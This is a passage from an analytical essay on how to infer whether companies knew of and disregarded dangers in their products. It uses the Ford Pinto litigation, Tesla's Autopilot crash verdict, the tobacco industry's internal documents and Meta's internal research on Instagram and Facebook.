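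Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, recommends his article as the best resource on the case (*Posts Tagged 'Ford'*). Years later, a columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto mentioned exploding Pintos, and a Ford manager who did not want to be named wrote in to point out Schwartz's findings.

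Schwartz also thought that retellings had exaggerated the number of deaths. Dowie's article put the number at 500 or more. When NHTSA issued its first defect report on the Pinto in May 1978, it had counted 38 fire crashes and 26 deaths from fire, according to the Center for Auto Safety, which had petitioned for a recall. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of the cars on the road and the same share of fatal accidents with a fire.

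None of this cleared Ford entirely. The Pinto did somewhat worse than the average small car in fatal fires after rear-end crashes, the kind of crash the lawsuits were about. Schwartz accepted that Ford was liable, though he found the punitive damages hard to justify.

### What the jury in *Grimshaw* saw

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto's fuel tank burst, and fire filled the car. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

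In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the Court of Appeals of California upheld the reduced award. Its opinion is not a neutral history, because appeal courts tell the facts in the light most favourable to the winners, but much of the evidence came from Ford's own files. Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos. When a moving barrier hit prototypes from the rear at 21 miles per hour, their tanks slid forward and split. When a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier at the same speed, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head behind the axle went through the tank.

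Ford also had a good idea of which changes would help. In crash tests, tanks with rubber bladders inside did not leak at 21 miles per hour, and cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31. According to the court, a shield between the tank and the axle housing would have cost $2.35 per car, and a nylon bladder between $5.25 and $8. For $15.30, Ford could have given the car a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more room to crumple. Together these changes would have protected the tank against a car the size of the Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour, so they would probably have saved Gray.

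Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that Ford's top managers knew about the tank and went ahead to save money. Ford said it had pushed Copp out for absences and poor work, while Copp said it was for speaking up about safety. Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up to his own superiors, so the jury did not have to rely on Copp alone.

The most useful document is a report that engineers presented to a meeting of senior managers in April 1971. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit Ford's cars with bladders or protective "flak suits", which would cost $4 to $8 each. The delay would save $20.9 million. It made no difference to Gray, who died two years before even the earlier date. But Ford built her car six months after the meeting, when its managers had already heard how little a fix would cost. The court's description of the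 report covers the savings and the expected federal standard but, unlike the notorious memo, includes no estimate of how many people might burn.

The trial judge kept that memo from the jury but let Copp testify that Ford weighed life and limb against profits. The judge also excluded accident statistics from Washington State, which Ford offered to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to burn their occupants. That ruling was defensible because the study covered few Pinto fires and mixed early cars with later, modified ones, but it left the jury without that comparison.

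A second jury heard much more about rival cars. In August 1978 a van hit a Pinto in Indiana and three teenage girls died in the fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. The law professor Richard Epstein describes how Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles by arguing that local feeling was too hostile. Ford's lawyers showed films of the same kind of van hitting other small cars and causing similar damage, and in 1980 the jury acquitted the company. Prosecutors had to meet a higher standard of proof than Grimshaw's lawyers did, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other.

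Independent tests give the comparison some support. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove cars into the backs of parked ones at just under 40 miles per hour. The Pinto's tank tore on the axle housing and leaked more than a quart a minute, and a Chevrolet Vega's tank tore on a shock absorber bracket. But these were single crashes at a fairly high speed, and the Pinto's reputation comes from what happened at lower speeds.

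### A recall coordinator who saw no problem

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972 with long-standing objections to how companies behaved, and a year later he was coordinating its recalls. His memoir of the job, *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992), describes how the Pinto fires looked to someone whose job was to notice them. He writes that he had about 100 recall campaigns to run and a steady flow of reports about broken wheels and failed brakes. He flagged a case if the failures were frequent or had a cause he could trace. The few reports he received of Pintos "lighting up" after slow collisions met neither condition.

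Then Gioia saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot. He was revolted, and put the car forward for a possible recall even though he had little evidence on file. His colleagues wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. At that point nobody in the office knew about the pre-launch crash tests.

When the office did learn of them, it reconsidered. The staff compared the Pinto with competitors' small cars and decided that it was "merely the worst of a bad lot". Gioia voted against a recall again. He drove a Pinto himself throughout this time and later sold it to his sister.

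Gioia explains that he was following a script, a mental routine that experienced people use to recognize a problem and decide what to do about it. His script did not include ethical questions, and he had learned to suppress his feelings to get through the work. He grants that this explanation might be self-serving, and he wrote it long after the events. The sale to his sister is harder to dismiss, because people don't manufacture that kind of evidence. It suggests that he honestly thought the car was acceptable.

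Ignorance explains the first vote well, but not the second, because by then the office had the test results and still reached the same decision. Gioia and his colleagues therefore seem to fail the counterfactual test, but they were asking whether the Pinto was unusual, and it was not very unusual. That standard can leave a whole class of dangerous cars on the road even if nobody is callous. It also explains little about the executives who approved the car, since they had the crash results from the start and Gioia's office did not.

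A man who handled Pinto reports at Ford repeats the story that the company used the 1973 memo to reject a fix for the tank, and cites Dowie as his source. He had to learn about the memo's calculation from a magazine, which is some evidence that it played little part in the decisions he saw.

### From a calculation to indifference

The popular argument against Ford can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: The firm wrote down a comparison between the cost of a safety measure and the injuries it would prevent.

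Premise 2: The firm rejected the measure because of that comparison.

Premise 3: A firm that rejects a safety measure because of such a comparison gives little or no weight to the people it will injure.

Conclusion: The firm was indifferent.

The first premise is true of the 1973 memo, though only for rollovers. The second is false of the Pinto's tank, because the memo came too late and dealt with another kind of crash. Ford used the comparison to oppose the federal rule, but NHTSA still adopted a rollover test for cars built from September 1975. The second premise is more plausible for the engineers' report of April 1971, since Ford did sell the cars without bladders or flak suits. But that report, as the court describes it, weighed the cost of the fixes against a deadline and never put a price on the injuries, so it does not satisfy the first premise. The argument works only if a single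 document satisfies both premises, and the Pinto record does not seem to contain one.

The third premise matters most for other companies, but it is wrong as stated. Regulators put prices on lives whenever they decide which safety rules are worth having. Courts do the same when they apply the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 case about an unattended barge. In *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, Taylor traces the test that most American courts use for defective designs to the same formula.

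California adopted a version of that test about two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury. Under it, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury may consider the cost of a safer design among other factors. A company can hardly prove this without the kind of arithmetic that horrified people in the memo. Ford asked for jury instructions on both this test and consumer expectations, but the judge gave only the one on consumer expectations.

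A firm that puts a monetary value on injuries has at least treated them as a reason to spend money. An indifferent firm would not need to count them unless a regulator or its own lawyers wanted the figures. The existence of a calculation is therefore weak evidence of indifference, and may even be evidence against it. The figures the firm used, starting with the value it assigned to a life, can be much more revealing.

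With the memo's other figures unchanged, the rollover change would have paid for itself if each death were valued at about $690,000. NHTSA's figure of $200,000 consisted mostly of lost earnings and included only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Regulators later switched to estimates of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, which are far higher. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million, or about $1.8 million in 1972 prices. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth more than $320 million, far more than the change would have cost. By present standards, the memo set the value of a life far too low. But Ford took the number from its regulator, so the number is better evidence about the methods of the time than about Ford. A firm that chose a lower value than its regulator's, or counted only the victims likely to sue, would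 have more to explain.

The number of deaths was uncertain too. An early federal evaluation credited the whole fuel-leak standard with preventing 400 deaths a year in car crashes, and a later one found no effect on deaths.

The result can also depend on which fix the firm considers. Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats in 1978. Fitting the $15.30 package to all of them would have cost about $23 million. At $200,000 each, the 26 deaths that NHTSA counted come to $5.2 million, so the package fails the Hand formula by a wide margin. The shield, at $2.35 per car, would have cost about $3.5 million, and it passes if it would have prevented at least 18 of those deaths. Both sums leave out injuries and all deaths after the count, and nobody at Ford had the count in 1970. They still show how a firm can get the answer it wants by comparing the harm only with an expensive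 fix. In the recall, Ford fitted a plastic shield and a longer filler pipe.

Refusing a cheap fix is better evidence of indifference than writing down a calculation that weighs safety against cost. General Motors, for example, turned down an improvement to its ignition key that cost less than a dollar a car. An investigator should ask what the cheapest measure that engineers thought would work cost, and why managers said they didn't use it. "Too expensive" is a poor reason to reject a $2.35 shield. Doubt about whether the shield would hold is a better one, though it should have led to another test.

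How a firm handles the result also matters. Ford sent the rollover analysis to its regulator, which could check the figures and eventually ignored the conclusion. A firm that has weighed a risk fairly should usually be able to show an outsider how it did so. Hiding the analysis looks worse, but fear of how a jury will react also gives companies a motive for secrecy.

### How jurors react to the arithmetic

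In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punish companies more heavily for doing a cost-benefit analysis. He gave several hundred jury-eligible people short accounts of a carmaker that had not fixed a dangerous design, and varied whether the company had analysed the risks and costs. The mock jurors were also harsher when the analysis used a higher value for a life. A court should want the reverse, because a higher value leads a company to spend more on safety. Viscusi's explanation was that the larger figure gave jurors a higher starting point for judging how much it would take to punish the company.

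Like the students in the Duluth drawbridge experiment, the participants decided alone, after reading only a page or two. The legal psychologist Neil Vidmar criticised mock-jury research on punitive damages for similar reasons. The oil company Exxon had paid for part of that research, including work that Viscusi and four colleagues collected in a book in 2002. When the US Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 2008, it declined to rely on this research because of the funding.

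Some of the effect may also be reasonable. The law reserves punitive damages for companies that knew about a danger, and a written estimate of deaths is strong evidence that a company knew. Jurors who treated the analysis that way were following the law. Their reaction to the higher value of life is harder to defend, since a company that values a life at $4 million knows no more about the danger than one that values it at $1 million.

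Taylor, writing as a Harvard law student in the early 1990s, proposed that courts let companies withhold their own critical safety analyses when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages. This would let engineers write frankly, but it might also have kept the Pinto's crash tests out of the punitive damages case. Those tests were much stronger evidence of what Ford's managers knew than any dollar value placed on a life. Judges could do less harm by admitting the documents and telling jurors that manufacturers are legally expected to weigh cost against safety.

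### Tesla and the misuse it expected

A company can make the same sort of trade-off without putting a monetary value on a life. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

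Tesla had good reason to expect drivers to misuse Autopilot. Its manual told them to use the steering feature on motorways with controlled access, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash the year before, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. General Motors was by then selling a system that worked only on mapped motorways and watched the driver's eyes with a camera. Tesla argued that no such limit was needed because the driver decides where it is safe to use the system.

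At trial Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted fault. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash. This is a serious argument about what caused the death, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that Tesla knew drivers would stop paying attention and left the system available on roads it was not designed for.

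In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame for a pedestrian's death involving a Model S on Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report on the appeal. Florida allows punitive damages for gross negligence, which it defines as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's safety. The award therefore suggests that the jurors took a harsh view of Tesla's attitude, but we cannot tell from it whether they thought its managers had weighed the risk badly or never weighed it.

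In July 2026, while the case was before a federal appeals court, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, and argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The $200 million in punitive damages is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about one and a half times the victims' whole loss, so whether it exceeds the three-times limit depends on which sum the court uses. Florida's limit also depends on the defendant's state of mind. It rises to four times the compensation if the company was motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain and its managers actually knew that injury was highly likely. No limit applies if the company specifically meant to harm the victim.

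## Tobacco: private knowledge and public denial

Cigarette makers left a much clearer record than Ford or General Motors. For more than forty years they told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful, while many of their scientists, lawyers and executives wrote to one another as if the main questions were settled. Their files rule out ignorance for most of that time, though more clearly on some subjects than on others.

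### How the files came out

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Dick Scruggs and Mike Moore, two lawyers preparing to sue the industry, leaked the documents to Congress. In 1994 someone using the name "Mr. Butts" also sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Brown & Williamson sued the university to get the documents back and lost. Glantz and his colleagues described them in a medical journal in the summer of 1995, starting with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

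A lawsuit by the state of Minnesota removed most of the doubt about whether these papers were representative. A leaker chooses what to take, so they might have been the worst few thousand pages from an otherwise decent company. Minnesota's lawyers obtained tens of millions of pages from the whole industry in discovery, and the files went into a public depository in Minneapolis when the case settled in 1998. *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco's Search for Stronger Nicotine*, in the Los Angeles Times, mentions 7 million documents from Brown & Williamson's British affiliate, BATCo, alone. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now offers 14 million tobacco documents online, so readers can check quotations in context.

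### What the companies believed before 1964

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies and growers' associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers (archived as *TIRC Announced*). The sponsors said there was "no proof" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, advised by scientists with no stake in cigarettes.

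Much of this was defensible at the time. Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that the companies had committed fraud, but even she acknowledged in a heading that scientists reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, publicly doubted that the early studies showed causation, although he was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that their pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them and that they had kept them.

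The sentence about what the sponsors believed is harder to defend. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. But one chemist's review doesn't show what the president of Reynolds believed eleven months later. In December 1953 several company presidents also agreed not to advertise any brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what", as their public relations firm put it. This shows they were worried about the accusation, but not that they believed it, since people also joke about accusations they think are false.

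The private evidence grew stronger over the next few years. In 1958 three scientists from the British industry toured North American laboratories and tobacco companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, gave his superiors a list of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke and proposed a major programme to reduce them. Kluger writes in *The writings of Richard Kluger* that almost 27 years later the company's lawyers said nothing in this memo showed that Wakeham thought these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people. Kluger asks why Wakeham then wanted such a large research programme. The question is fair, though a company might also spend money to remove substances it only suspected of causing cancer.

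Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, was more definite in September 1962, calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* quotes another passage from his paper (which it lists as archive number 504822823), in which he asked whether a company that pleaded "not guilty" or "not proven" could justify withholding its data on smoke because publishing them might cost it money.

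### Nicotine in 1963 and 1994

In July 1963 Brown & Williamson was waiting for a report on smoking from the US Surgeon General. Its parent company, British American Tobacco, had paid for research on nicotine under the name Project Hippo. In a cable of 3 July, reproduced in Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3*, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, called it "undesirable" to submit this and other work to the Surgeon General. Two weeks later he wrote in a memo, archived as 1802.05, that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug.

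The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the office did not describe nicotine as addictive until 1988. Yeaman, a company lawyer, had therefore used a stronger word than the government did, after his company had decided to withhold the research behind it from the government. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) traces research and comments on nicotine by other employees of the two companies from 1962 to 1984.

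His memo is weaker evidence about cancer. Yeaman introduced his list of diseases as what "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say", so he was predicting an accusation, although Frontline's commentary treats the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer. When he gave his own opinion, he wrote that the odds were "greatly against" showing that nothing in smoke contributes to cancer. He was plainly aware of a substantial risk, which falls just short of knowledge but satisfies the mental part of recklessness.

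In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, testified under oath to a congressional committee. Each said he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Yeaman's memo was 31 years old, and it does not prove that his company's chief executive in 1994 had read it. Saying "I believe" also made the executives' answers hard to prosecute as perjury. The Justice Department investigated but never charged them. They could argue that only drugs that intoxicate their users, such as heroin, are addictive. This position was respectable in 1964 but weak by 1994, when Reynolds's own researchers had recently written, "We are basically in the nicotine business."

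### "Doubt is our product"

The best-known line in the archive, "Doubt is our product," comes from a nine-page Brown & Williamson paper of 1969 about adding a defence of smoking to cigarette advertisements. The paper's reasoning was that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The line looks like a confession, and people often quote it as one.

SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, which gives the archive number as 690010951, adds context that weakens this reading. The author was probably a brand marketing supervisor, though SourceWatch calls that an educated guess. The proposal's stated aims include telling people "the real facts about smoking and health", and a neighbouring document sets the goal of removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. Marketing staff had little reason to pretend to one another, so they may have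 meant it. The proposal therefore does little to show that whoever wrote it knew cigarettes were killing people, though it is good evidence of how the company planned to influence the public.

George Weissman, a senior executive at Philip Morris, wrote a more revealing memo on 29 January 1964, less than three weeks after the Surgeon General's report came out. SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* quotes his advice that the industry soon provide answers to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Weissman seems to have cared less about whether the answers were true than about whether they would keep people smoking.

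### Lawyers and laboratories

The research committee announced in the Frank Statement later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It funded academic scientists, but lawyers had a large say in other parts of the industry's research. Kessler's opinion has separate sections on their involvement in the council's "special projects" and on several numbered "Lawyers' Special Accounts". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), describes the special projects as a way to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits and for the industry's public statements. A summary of opinion inside the industry, in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), calls attorneys "the final censor on industry efforts".

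Any defendant may pay for expert witnesses, and companies have good reasons to ask lawyers about sensitive studies. These practices were a problem for the tobacco industry because it had promised the public disinterested research.

The companies also tried to limit what they found out for themselves. In 1968 Wakeham mentioned a "gentleman's agreement" among them not to do biological research in their own laboratories, and complained that competitors were breaking it. Reynolds was one of the companies doing this research. In 1970 it closed the laboratory that staff called the Mouse House, where its scientists had been exposing animals to smoke, and dismissed 26 people.

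At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The company stopped them from publishing a paper on the finding and closed their laboratory in 1984. When they later discussed their work, the company's lawyers accused them in writing of breaching their confidentiality agreements and threatened to act if they did it again.

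These events point to different states of mind. An agreement not to do a kind of experiment resembles willful blindness if the parties suspected what the experiments would show. Closing a laboratory might only be a budget cut. But blocking a paper requires somebody to know what is in it, so Philip Morris could not later claim ignorance of the rat results.

Lawyers also managed what remained on file. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer listed scientific papers to remove as "deadwood", considered shipping them to England, and advised that nobody make notes about it. Records still went missing after the old secrecy ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven senior Philip Morris executives violated the court's order to preserve documents during the federal lawsuit. Kessler barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

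### How Kessler inferred intent

The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999 under a law against racketeering. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury. Over nine months, she took live testimony from 84 witnesses and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. To find fraud, she had to decide that the companies meant to deceive, not just that their statements were false.

The appeal court's opinion mentions these pairs of private and public statements:

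| Company | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | In 1969 Wakeham gave the company's president, Joseph Cullman, information about smoking in pregnancy | In 1971 Cullman denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies |
| R.J. Reynolds | Its scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later, it advertised the link between smoking and disease as "an open controversy" |
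| BATCo | A 1978 memo observed that most habitual smokers who switch to a weaker brand "compensate" | It and other companies sold low-tar brands as less harmful |
| Philip Morris | A former scientist described "widespread acceptance" among executives that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking | Its president said cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears |

Cullman's case is the strongest because the same man received the information and then denied it within two years. The Reynolds pair is more dramatic but proves less, because smoke can contain carcinogens even if no one has shown that it causes disease at the doses smokers get.

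For most of the false statements, Kessler had no proof that the speaker had read a particular report, so she inferred knowledge from the speaker's position. Most were chief executives, vice-presidents or heads of research, who would be expected to know their company's research and long-term plans, and she called it "absurd" to think they did not know their statements were false. The inference is much safer here than it would be at GM, because the tobacco companies designed and advertised their products around what the research had found.

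William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, gave some of the best evidence of what tobacco executives privately knew. He testified that when he discussed the science with executives, they did not dispute it and mostly talked about how the company should respond. Philip Morris had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an implicit admission that the ones on sale caused disease. Managers might overlook a memo about the hazard, but it is hard to see why they would have hired him for this work without knowing about it.

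Kessler also had a letter from William Kloepfer, head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. Kloepfer warned the institute's president that somebody might conclude that the industry's "basic position" consisted of false or misleading statements made to sell cigarettes. He did not quite say the position was false, but he clearly saw that an honest examination might discredit it.

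In 2009 the appeal court upheld the fraud findings against the manufacturers and most of Kessler's orders. It dismissed two trade bodies from the case and sent four issues about the orders back to her. The judges held that she did not need a theory of collective intent because she had enough evidence about individual executives. They added that the executives had at least shown reckless disregard for whether their statements were true, which was also enough to support the fraud findings.

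R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing partly that nobody had found that any individual said anything they believed to be false. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about Cullman, or with Kessler's conclusion that some of the companies' representatives had "willfully" said things they knew were untrue. But Reynolds was right that for most statements the evidence about individuals was indirect.

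### Which years the defence covers

Scientific disagreement is a good defence for 1954 but gets weaker after that. By 1962 it no longer fits what Rodgman was telling Reynolds, and after the Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, it hardly helps anyone who ran a cigarette company. The defence lasts longer for addiction, because experts disagreed about the word until the 1980s.

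The companies also argued that everyone had heard about the risks, so their denials couldn't have mattered to smokers. The appeal court answered that the legal question was whether a reasonable person would consider the subject important, not whether they would believe the companies. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor summarises the argument as "everyone knew but no one had proof". The argument may reduce what a company owes to someone who started smoking in 1972, since he had been warned. But it undermines any claim that the companies were ignorant of the risks, because they would have known what everyone else knew.

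By the early 1970s, tobacco companies knew that people who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to puff harder and more often to get the same nicotine, and so take in more tar than the label suggests. For some time the companies understood this better than health researchers or regulators did. They compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, saying that everyone knows eating more of them adds up. The comparison fails because smokers adjust their puffs largely without noticing, so they had no way to discover the problem for themselves.

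The last defence is that employees held different views, and the marketing papers of 1969 support this. That defence can excuse a brand manager who repeated what he had heard, but it is much weaker for Cullman, whose head of research had told him otherwise.

### Comparing what a firm tells different audiences

The tobacco cases suggest checking whether a firm has told one audience about a danger that it denies to another. If it has, it cannot be ignorant of the danger. Suppose the hypothetical charger company warns its insurer, to get the right cover, that its chargers overheat with old batteries, and in the same month tells customers that it has no evidence of any danger. The managers might have missed a warning in an engineer's files, but they used this information themselves when they arranged the insurance.

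A private statement shows that a public denial was dishonest only if the two are about the same thing and equally definite. A company can suspect that its product causes cancer and honestly say that nobody has proved it, as the Frank Statement's sponsors may have done. The people who knew and the people who made the denial also need to overlap. If the insurance department knows about the batteries and the advertising department does not, the contradiction may only mean that the two departments never talk to each other. So it matters who approved the public statement and what they had been told.

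A careful firm can also learn to avoid contradicting itself. *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* reproduces a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described the industry's approach as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". An investigator should therefore compare the impression the public got with what the firm believed, and not just check individual sentences for lies. Agreement between a firm's public and private statements counts in its favour only if its lawyers have not been removing damaging documents from its files.

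Even a perfect contradiction between what a firm knew privately and what it said publicly shows only that the firm knew and deceived people, not how much weight it gave to the harm. The recklessness the appeal court found concerned the truth of statements, not smokers' lives. A company could work hard to make its product safer and still lie about the danger because it feared lawsuits. Philip Morris did hire Farone, and Kessler concluded that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

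Yeaman's memo shows how mixed the motives could be. He wanted the industry to pay for massive research into lung cancer and to stop repeating "not proven". He also thought Brown & Williamson had a "strong moral obligation" to share a new filter with its competitors if it worked. And he proposed that companies voluntarily print a health warning on their packets, partly because it would help them argue in court that smokers had accepted the risk.

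Printed warnings would have cost tobacco companies almost nothing, but no major company adopted them until Congress required them from 1966. This is stronger evidence of indifference than the gap between the industry's private and public statements. The obvious explanation is that warnings might have persuaded some customers to stop smoking, which would have reduced sales but was also the whole benefit of warning them.

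CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports Kessler's finding that Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers in the case, had left the conspiracy in 1997. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and put disclosures on its packets. It had only 2.4 per cent of the market and was settling lawsuits, so it had less to lose and more to gain from candour than its rivals. According to Kessler, the larger companies were still making misleading statements when their trial began in 2004.

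## Social media: internal research whose meaning is disputed

By 1962, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming. Researchers at Meta have had weaker evidence about Instagram. Their studies suggested that it harmed some teenagers but did not establish how many, or whether the app was the cause, and scientists outside the company still disagree about both. In the lawsuits that followed, the two sides often addressed different claims, because "Meta knew" can mean several things.

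### The Instagram slides

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who had worked on political misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to US regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The most quoted documents were presentations about Instagram. Researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

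The figure came from a survey in which teenagers said which of a dozen problems, such as loneliness or anxiety, they had recently had, and whether Instagram made each one better, worse or neither. Among girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent answered "worse". The slide's heading overstated this, because the figure left out girls who had not felt bad about their bodies. If two in five of the girls surveyed had the problem, those who answered "worse" would be about 13 per cent of all the girls surveyed.

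Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, made this point in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). She added that for each of the other eleven problems, girls who had it were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Some of the other findings came from only 40 teenagers. The *Journal* had reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent in Britain and 6 per cent in the United States traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed. A few days later the company published two of the presentations, with notes that criticised its researchers' headings and warned that the method could not support causal claims.

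She was right about the denominator, and the warning about cause was also fair. People are poor judges of what makes them unhappy, so their answers could overstate or understate Instagram's harm. A girl who compares herself with her classmates all day may blame Instagram because that is where she notices it, and another may be worse off because of the app without realising it.

But 1 per cent is not reassuring for an app with millions of teenage users. The researchers also wrote their headings for colleagues, not the press, and evidently thought "we make body image issues worse" a reasonable summary. The *Journal* reported that senior executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited it. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental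 health. That may have been true of some of the research, but his statement left out the other findings.

### Project Mercury

Unlike a survey, an experiment can test whether using an app affects people's mood. Researchers pay a randomly chosen group of users to stay off the app, then compare their mood with that of people who kept using it. Meta began planning such a study, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in late 2019.

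Most of what the public knows about Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week comes from a brief by lawyers for school districts suing the company, which became public in November 2025. According to the brief, participants in early tests reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief says Meta then called off further work, did not publish the results, and internally attributed them to the "existing media narrative" about the company. A staff researcher nevertheless wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", with an unhappy face. Another employee worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco industry.

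Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said it showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. This objection is serious because participants knew they had given up Facebook for the week, so the study had no placebo. People who had read for years that Facebook was making them miserable may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

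However, the researchers would have known before they started that participants would notice. If the pilot was meant to test whether expectations would overwhelm the result, stopping it was reasonable. If Meta identified the flaw only after seeing the result, the flaw looks more like an excuse. An investigator could ask whether the company had accepted the same method in studies that favoured it. She could also ask whether anyone proposed a better version, such as one that recorded participants' expectations in advance, and what the reply was.

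Meta helped run a much larger deactivation study later in 2020. It paid for the work and its staff took part, but outside academics had the final say over what the papers reported. This makes it harder to argue that the company was determined never to learn the answer, but it doesn't excuse Meta for withholding the first result.

### What independent experiments find

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists studied 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them about $100 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. The first version of the paper came out in January 2019, so Meta could have learned without Project Mercury that people who leave Facebook tend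 to report feeling better.

The larger study with Meta covered about 35,000 people in the weeks before the 2020 election, and Allcott and colleagues reported the results on mood in 2025. Participants who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.04, concentrated among women under 25.

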